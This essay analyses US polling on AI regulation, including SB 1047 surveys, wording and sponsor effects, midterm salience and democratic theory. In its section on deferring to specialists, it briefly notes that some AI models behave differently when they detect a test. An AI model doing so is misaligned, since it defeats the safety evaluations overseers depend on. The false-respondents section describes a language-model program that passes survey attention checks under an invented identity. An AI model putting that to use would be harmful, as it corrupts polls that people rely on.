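Both explanations predict that individuals will often change their answers and that many will choose "not sure" when a poll offers it. They differ on the effect of wording. People who answer at random pull any result towards an even split, whereas Zaller and Feldman would expect arguments to push answers in a particular direction, including among well-informed people. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that reframing a question changed support in only two of four issue areas, and he later accepted that his theory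 overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

Random answers can't by themselves explain the largest majorities on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 91% of the voters who took a side preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. If only 30% of them had firm opinions and the rest flipped coins, support could not have exceeded 65%. With the rest flipping coins, support could reach 91% only if at least 81% had firm opinions. So either most of these voters have a real preference, or something about the question pushes people without one toward the same answer.

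### Do the same people repeat their answers?

Evidence on whether individuals keep the same opinions over time is scarce. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on opinion about AI. The Annenberg survey questioned 1,241 people twice in 2026 and found that their answers changed little on average, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

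Totals have also been steady in other polls. The Program for Public Consultation found 84% support in 2024 for banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements, 80% in a later survey and 82% in February 2026. Support for labelling deepfakes was 83%, 80% and 86%. But as the earlier example shows, totals can stay steady even when many people change their answers.

Another of Converse's tests is whether a person's answers fit together, since random answers to related questions would not. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that people who worried more about AI, or expected more harm from it, were more likely to support a pause. Those who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Support for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA had weaker links with worry and fear of extinction, and those links were not robust. Opinions on a pause therefore fit together to some extent, although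 a general liking or dislike of AI could produce the same pattern without much thought about policy.

### Rival polls on a California bill

Polling on SB 1047 is the clearest case of wording affecting results. This California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024).

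The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, asked about SB 1047 in July, and its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows 59% in support. In August, a Bold Decision poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which was promoting opposition to the bill, found 28% support (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

| | AIPI, 9 July | Bold Decision for the Chamber, 9–12 August |
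|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters in California |
| Description of the bill | Developers must run safety tests, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | A new state agency would determine how developers can build AI, and small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars |
| Argument in favour | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
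| Argument against | Red tape could harm innovation, drive companies away and hurt small developers most | Companies could leave, taking investment and jobs with them |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% |
| Not sure or neutral | 22% | 26% |

Timing is unlikely to explain the gap, because another AIPI poll in early August found 65% support, according to The American Prospect. Question order probably contributed. Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. That would have had people thinking about jobs when they answered the question about the bill.

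The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came from the bill's text on penalties. But the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, which excluded almost all small start-ups. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill". His criticism was fair about start-ups but less so about the agency, since AIPI's own July survey described a new state division to oversee compliance.

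The results follow the order that Zaller and Feldman would predict. Support was highest, at 77%, in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which described the tests and safeguards, listed the disasters they were meant to prevent, and mentioned no drawbacks. It was lower in AIPI's poll, which gave both sides, and lowest in the Chamber's, which gave only the case against. The samples differed, so not all of the difference comes from wording, but voters clearly didn't have a firm opinion of this bill. Even the Chamber's poll did not find a majority against it.

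In September, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a poll jointly with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports three measures from the same 1,018 likely voters:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill, after a description and arguments on both sides | 62% | 25% |
| Agreement with supporters or opponents, after further arguments | 54% | 28% |
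| Agreement with supporters or opponents, after hearing who they were | 48% | 33% |

This is better evidence than either side's own polls because a critic of the bill had a say in the wording. Support fell as people heard more, but it still exceeded opposition. Between the second question and the third, which named supporters and critics, the share of Democrats siding with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while the Republican share barely changed, from 46% to 47%. The named critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. Some Democrats may have been following politicians they trusted, in which case a campaign by party leaders could change opinion on a bill quite quickly.

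### Who chooses "not sure"?

In AIPI's July survey, uncertainty also depended on the question. While 22% were unsure whether they supported SB 1047, 38% of the same sample were unsure whether their representatives should vote for it. On the bill's individual parts, 20% were unsure about requiring safety measures and 34% about creating the state division. People seem to find it easier to judge a purpose than an institution, as answers to the national questions about the AI Safety Institute also suggested.

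On one question, which apparently had no "not sure" option, 60% of respondents said the bill was "just right", 25% said it was "not aggressive enough" and 14% said it was "too aggressive". Many of them must have been unsure whether they supported the bill at all, yet they still rated its strictness. "Just right" is an easy answer for someone with no view, so the 60% is weak evidence that Californians had judged the bill's details.

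In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and 12% answered "don't know" when asked whether AI and robots require careful management, compared with about a quarter when asked whether AI would create or destroy jobs. If people without opinions usually choose "don't know" when it is offered, most Americans had at least a leaning on the general principle of careful management. But some may have been reluctant to admit that they had no view.

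### When wording makes little difference

Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll repeated a YouGov question about pausing some kinds of AI research, with a few changes. One YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders and added the opposing view of others. It found 51% support and 25% opposition, compared with 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition across three versions of YouGov's question.

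The counterargument may not explain the lower support in Rethink Priorities' poll, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The number of signatories, the answer options or the samples could explain the gap instead. Among people who took a side, about 67% supported a pause in Rethink Priorities' poll and 74% in that YouGov version. A seven-point drop would remove the majority for a policy with 52% support, but here it left supporters well ahead.

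Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether respondents read about "AI", "robots" or both in a statement that the technology requires careful management. The Centre for the Governance of AI reports no significant difference in agreement between the three groups. For "AI and robots", 82% of Americans agreed and 6% disagreed.

In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked which of ten applications used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, again choosing the term at random. The term significantly changed the answers for nine of the ten applications. Respondents could tell the technologies apart, so they had not simply overlooked the words when they said they wanted careful management of whichever one they read about.

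This is good evidence that the principle is popular regardless of the label, but the experiment did not vary the call for careful management, which was the easiest part to agree with. Few people want anyone to manage a powerful technology carelessly, and the statement named no rule, regulator or cost. A lack of wording effects can also mean that people are ignoring details. The same survey asked whether AI and automation would create or eliminate jobs, giving different groups a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, and the period made no significant difference to the answers. Someone with a careful forecast would probably give different answers for 10 years and for 50.

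### Acquiescence

Zhang and Dafoe asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which leaves the answers open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If 20 people in every 100 agree with anything a pollster says, and the other 80 are evenly divided on whether the government should require safety tests for AI, then 60 will agree with a statement that it should.

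| Statement | Agree from habit | Agree from conviction | Total agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The government should require safety tests" | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| "Companies should be free to release AI without tests" | 20 | 40 | 60 |

A pollster who used only the first statement would report a 60% majority for tests, and one who used only the second would report a 60% majority against them. Giving each statement to a random half of the sample would reveal the problem, because agreement with the two contradictory statements would add up to 120%. The extra 20% is the share of people who agree with whatever statement they are given.

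Acquiescence could therefore turn an even split into a modest majority, but it is unlikely to explain a very large one. An evenly divided public would produce the 82% to 6% result only if about 86% of those who gave an opinion would agree with any statement. Acquiescence probably added some points to the 82%, and to Quinnipiac's 86% support for independent safety standards. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions avoid this problem, but their results still depend on how attractive the institute makes each option sound.

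### What sponsors choose

An organisation that pays for a poll can influence the result without falsifying anything. It picks the questions, the arguments and the respondents, and decides what to publish.

The Chamber's poll shows several of these choices. Rosenblatt's summary says voters were greatly concerned that bills like SB 1047 would damage innovation and jobs, but none of the five questions in the memo measured that concern separately. The memo doesn't name the Chamber as the sponsor. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber publicised the result in a Politico newsletter before releasing the full wording.

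Supporters of regulation make similar choices. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the David Binder poll that found 77% support. Support rose to 82% after respondents read more about the bill's main provisions. AIPI opened its account of the joint poll by saying that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. That ratio came from the most favourable of the three questions, and on the last question it was about 1.5.

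Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, chose to poll a population that suited its case. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of registered voters across the United States wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Most of these voters lived outside California, so they had less reason to worry about jobs leaving the state.

Descriptions of results need similar care. In June 2026, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project polled the districts of two members of Congress whose bill would limit state AI laws. The headline of its report, *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), reflects the group's own view of the bill. Supporters of such bills usually say they want a single national rulebook, and a poll that described the bill that way might well have had a different result.

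Wording also affected answers about who should regulate. When the Chamber simply asked voters to choose between federal and state policies on safe AI development, 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. In the joint AIPI poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate. These answers may reflect a consistent preference for federal rules, with state rules as a fallback. Quoting only one of the results would misrepresent what Californians wanted.

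### False respondents and missing experts

Opt-in panels pay people for completing surveys, which gives some of them a reason to rush, lie about who they are or answer many times. Even honest respondents can be careless. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people who finished faster than the median were less likely to tick items containing the word "robots" when asked which items used robotics.

Pollsters try to catch such people with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Rethink Priorities began with 2,523 respondents and kept the 2,444 who gave consent, answered the questions and passed its checks. Attention checks may no longer be enough, because in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that a program built on a language model could pass nearly all the standard ones while keeping up a consistent invented identity. Someone could use such a program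 to collect survey rewards or push a poll in a chosen direction.

How much harm false answers do depends on the size of the majority. Suppose that a share *f* of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 sample was false, and that every false respondent chose mandatory standards. Support among the real respondents would then be:

(0.78 − f) ÷ (1 − f)

If a tenth of the sample were false respondents who all answered in favor, real support would be about 76%. It would fall to half only if they made up 56% of the sample. Far fewer could produce a narrow majority. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 52% of Californians wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, and 4% of the sample answering this way would be enough to create that majority. False respondents who answered at random would instead make a large majority look smaller than it was.

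Polls are harder to corrupt when the pollster chooses whom to contact, because nobody can enrol invented people in bulk. David Binder Research drew its sample from the voter file, reached people by phone, email and text, and found strong support for safety tests. Annenberg and NORC, whose panels are probability-based, also found majorities concerned about weak regulation or the speed of development. Fraud in opt-in panels is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern, though it could have distorted particular percentages.

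The main worry with expert surveys is people who never answer. Critics of AI Impacts' 2023 survey suspected that researchers worried about extinction were more likely to take part. AI Impacts replied that about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and just the third mentioned extinction.

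AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is strong evidence that committed safety researchers did not create the result, but weaker evidence about researchers who never opened the survey. People willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about AI's future may differ from those who aren't, even if neither group has thought much about extinction.

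### Does information change people's views?

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, learning more about AI could change their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a small test of this at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human survival. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

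About 180 people attended, and 89 of them gave responses that could be matched across both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and newcomers' estimates changed most.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Higher estimate | Same | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
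| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| All matched participants | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |

The pattern fits the idea that people who know little about a subject are the easiest to influence. But only two experts changed their estimates, so the apparent movement in the other direction could easily be chance. The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already high and rose from 93% to 96%, while the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

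The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its views are weak evidence of how most people would react. In other surveys, about 70% of American voters and 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement about priority. Some participants may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and nobody measured whether the changes lasted. They also didn't ask about rules, so someone who left more worried might still have opposed a licensing scheme.

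A deliberative poll would be a better test. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts with opposing views, and then repeat the survey. Ideally, a second random group answers both surveys without deliberating, so that organisers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write recommendations, which makes it better at producing proposals than at measuring opinion.

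Organisers have tried both methods on AI. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for Meta in which participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2024, a panel of 60 Belgian citizens discussed AI policy for the European Union. Neither exercise shows whether Americans would still want mandatory safety tests after a weekend of hearing from both sides.

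The University of Maryland's surveys come closer to measuring settled opinions because they give people arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a decision. After reading these arguments, majorities in both parties favoured the AI rules the university tested in 2025. But respondents read the arguments alone, in minutes, and couldn't ask anyone whether they were true.

### Which results hold up

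The preference for some binding safety rules over none holds up best. It appears in forced-choice questions, where a tendency to agree with any statement can't explain it, and in samples that are hard to fill with false respondents. It also appeared when a sceptic of AI regulation helped to write the wording. The Chamber's poll is the main exception, but it described a bill with penalties and no stated safety purpose, and few people would support such a bill on any subject.

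Exact percentages are much less reliable. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 59% to 77% even in polls that described its safety purpose, so the difference between 70% and 80% support for a similar rule means little unless the same pollster asked the same question. Opinions on a particular agency, or on state versus federal control, look less settled than opinions on safety tests. Support for a pause is real but seems to depend more on the alternatives offered. Among researchers, support for more safety research probably isn't due to non-response bias.

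It is still unknown whether individuals keep their views, but a pollster could find out fairly cheaply by asking the same 2,000 people twice, six months apart, to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, with a "no opinion" option both times. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same position after two years, but a high rate of repeated answers in this poll would not be enough to show that views are settled. If 91% of those taking a side choose standards, about 83% would give the same answer twice even if everyone's second answer were unrelated to their first. The share of opponents who were still opposed the second time would be more informative. It would be about 9% if people had no settled views and far higher if they did.

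## How far should majority opinion decide policy?

Most Americans probably want some binding safety rules for AI. Whether that preference influences lawmakers depends largely on how much voters care about it compared with other issues. People who trust the polls can still disagree about whether lawmakers should act on it.

### Why a large majority can lose

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, many voters feared AI without ranking it among their top issues. Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% held that view and included it. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because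 of rounding, but fear of extinction seems to have had little effect on how people ranked the issue.

Salience matters to politicians because each voter has one vote to cast for a candidate with positions on dozens of issues. Suppose 100,000 voters in a district divide as Quinnipiac's respondents did in September 2026, with 86% for independent safety standards and 9% against. If 1% of supporters and 15% of opponents would switch candidates over the issue, the opponents perhaps because their jobs depend on AI companies, a legislator who backs the standards gains 860 votes and loses 1,350. If 2% of supporters would switch, the legislator gains 1,720 votes, which is more than the 1,350 lost.

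Estimates of AI's importance to voters in 2026 range from under 1% to 56%, mainly because pollsters let people name different numbers of issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters rated 16 issues one at a time, and AI came 11th. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll that asked for the single most important issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan on what drove votes. The 56% figure comes from an exit poll in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

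| Survey, 2026 | What it measured | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October, cited by the Cato Institute | Most important issue in voting for Congress | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election, cited by Mills | What drove people's votes | 1% |
| The Argument, May–June, reported by Jain | Top two issues | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October | Top five issues for the president and Congress | 21% |
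| Pew Research Center, October | "Very important" to their vote | 44% |
| Exit poll, November, cited by Crowell & Moring | A "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress | 56% |

The first and last questions also combined AI with data centres. The first three rows are more useful to a legislator who wants to know how many people would switch candidates over AI. The last three mostly show how many people have the issue in mind at all. In Pew's survey, 84% said the economy was very important to their vote.

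### Did AI change votes in November 2026?

The clearest evidence comes from places where people voted directly on data centres. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between the parties in those areas. However, the Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some dealt only with zoning or approval. Communities that hold such votes are also likely to have many residents who already object.

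The results show that people can hold a firm preference on an issue that hardly affects how they vote for Congress. But they concern data centres rather than the testing of AI models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry.

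An effect is harder to find in the races between candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still predominantly voted Republican. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This association doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because many Democrats campaigned against them and some voters may have chosen a candidate first and adopted the candidate's view later.

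Industry money also seems to have achieved less than donors hoped. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in 2025. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups like it struggled to turn spending into victories. But some of the network's candidates would have lost in such a heavy Republican defeat whatever they said about AI.

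AI probably decided few votes nationally, but more in places where a data centre was in dispute. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. That conclusion is too strong, because the exit poll let people name several major factors in their vote.

### What political scientists have found

Political scientists agree that American policy and public opinion are linked, but disagree about how much opinion influences policy. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 clear shifts in public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion on 39 policies with state law. States where a policy was more popular were more likely to have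 it, but state law matched the majority view only about half the time. Matches were more common on prominent issues.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known challenge to the idea that majorities rule. They took 1,779 poll questions about proposed national policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. Support among people on middle incomes predicted policy quite well on its own, but that link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted. The government also tended to keep existing policies, adopting only about 43% of the changes that 80% of the public favoured.

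Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence with a statistical model. Omar Bashir's 2015 simulations suggested that Gilens and Page's model greatly underestimated the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Gilens and Page can answer that a middle class that gets its way because the rich agree with it is lucky rather than powerful, but 53% is a small advantage if the rich decide policy.

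The dispute matters less for AI than for taxes, because the rich and the middle class seem to agree about AI. In the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, even high earners narrowly agreed that AI regulation was necessary. The 43% figure is more useful here, because it implies that if AI resembles the issues Gilens and Page studied, an overwhelming majority that wants a change has slightly less than an even chance of getting it within four years.

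### What lawmakers have done

Federal policy has not followed the polls. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, although most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll had preferred required review.

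The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement.

Several states have passed binding rules on AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

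Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the act in court, and the governor signed the replacement before any ruling. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. In a national survey three months before the signing, 78% of adults favoured government tests for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

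The new Congress should be more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if everyone voted, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

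Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws, and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The changes would please many advocates of regulation but could lose the bill the votes needed to override a veto. States may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

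### Why a match doesn't show influence

Laws such as California's match the polls, but the polls didn't necessarily bring them about. When large majorities support almost every safety rule that a pollster describes, nearly any safety law will match public opinion, regardless of who wanted it or why.

Public opinion can't easily explain both of Newsom's decisions on AI safety bills in California. He vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although the jointly written poll had found majority support, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 was quite a different bill, centred on disclosure instead of liability for catastrophic harm. It also had Anthropic's endorsement and followed a report by experts whom Newsom had brought together after the veto.

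Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Nationally, most Republicans support rules of this kind, so most Utahns probably do too. If so, Utah did not pass a law even though opinion there was similar to opinion in the state that did.

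Lawmakers and voters can also react separately to the same event, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigners may write a bill and commission the poll that supports it, as happened with SB 1047. Some voters adopt the positions of their party's leaders.

An experiment can separate these possibilities. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent the results for each district to a random half of the state's 70 representatives. Representatives who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This suggests that polls can influence legislators, at least on an issue where they don't already know what their constituents think. Researchers could run the same experiment with an AI bill.

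### The case for following the majority

Robert Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon or shuts down a hospital's computers, people can't opt out of the harm, and most of them own no share of the company that built it. A developer that releases a risky model puts their safety at risk, so they should be able to refuse that risk. They can do so without technical knowledge, just as a patient can turn down an operation without understanding anaesthetics.

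Opponents can accept all this but deny that answering a poll counts as taking part. Some respondents make up an answer on the spot, and few have studied the alternatives. Citizens already have a say by electing representatives, who have time to read the bills and hear from both sides.

Lawmakers learn even less about voters' views on AI from elections than from polls. When an issue ranks 11th of 16, the winner learns almost nothing about how voters want companies to test their models. Legislators who ignored polls as well would hear mostly from people who could afford to lobby them. This is a good reason to treat large, repeated majorities as evidence of what people want, though legislators aren't bound to follow them.

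Dahl's principle also applies to people abroad and to future generations, who can't be surveyed, because both would share the risk. Foreign opinion would probably not reverse the direction of the American results, since clear majorities supported international AI law in all 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed.

### The case for deferring to specialists

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so a reassuring result may be worthless. Whether a particular test has this flaw is a technical question that an 86% majority could easily get wrong.

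In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 2%. Adding voters therefore makes the majority more reliable only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Most people asked whether a test can detect a deceptive model would be guessing, and their guesses wouldn't be independent, because many would rely on the same news reports.

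Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds power over them, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. On this view, writing technical standards to match a poll would wrong the people those standards failed to protect.

Expertise about tests doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how much danger other people should face, though. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answered would-be expert rulers with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This is a practical problem for AI because many leading specialists work for companies that the rules would restrict. Specialists and the public may also want different things, as they seem to on the speed of AI development.

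Those who favour deferring to specialists can reply that deference can have conditions. Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates and the FDA approve medicines, but it wrote their goals into law and can take the powers back. This is a reasonable answer, but anyone who gives it accepts that somebody other than the specialists should choose the goals.

### Public aims and specialist means

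Thomas Christiano developed a version of that compromise in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), where citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to legislators and experts. Nuclear safety shows how an aim can guide technical work. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. The commissioners chose the number themselves after taking public comments, but anyone can understand and debate it, and engineers can work out which designs meet it. A similar limit for AI would be harder to apply, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster nearly as well as the chance of a pump failing.

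Aims and means are also harder to separate than this suggests. Suppose regulators test 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A strict pass mark catches 9 of the dangerous models but also blocks 27 of the 90 safe ones. A lenient pass mark catches 6 and blocks 5. The strict mark therefore blocks about seven more safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. Choosing between them takes a value judgment as well as technical work, because the choice depends on how much people value safety compared with useful products.

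The compromise can still work despite this objection if specialists report such trade-offs instead of settling them alone. An elected committee or a citizens' assembly could decide whether stopping one dangerous model was worth blocking seven safe ones, and reconsider when better tests became available. California did something similar on a small scale when elected legislators decided what to require after experts recommended disclosure and incident reporting.

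This arrangement also fits the survey evidence better than either alternative, because Americans' views on safety testing seem more settled than their views on agencies.

### What a legislator can infer from 86%

Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, so a legislator in almost any district can infer that most constituents want developers to face more binding rules than they do now. Even if the question's wording and people's tendency to agree had added 15 points, support would still be 71%.

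The result helps much less in choosing between bills. Crowell & Moring list several bills that members of Congress have introduced or proposed, and each relies on a different part of the government.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main body responsible |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments | Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model in an emergency |
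| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down | Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Test and verify models | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development | A federal agency that does not yet exist |

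A supporter of the standards could favour any of the first three. The fourth goes further than Quinnipiac's question, but some of the 86% would no doubt vote for it too. An existing agency can also change. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale notes that the former AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice, and expects lawmakers to ask how its mission has changed.

The poll also doesn't show which developers the rules should cover. SB 1047 would have covered those that spent more than $100 million on training a model, while SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds are compatible with "independent safety standards".

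Support for independent standards also leaves their budget uncertain. In The Argument's discussion of its poll, Jerusalem Demsas said that voters who supported a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm might have been imagining $15,000 a year or $50,000. Supporters of independent standards could likewise be picturing an office of 50 inspectors or an agency of 2,000.

Finally, the question gave no date, so legislators who disagree about timing could cite the same 86%. At a conference in December 2026, Fiefia criticised a proposal to stop states from making certain AI rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Other legislators may want to give small companies that long to prepare for new duties.
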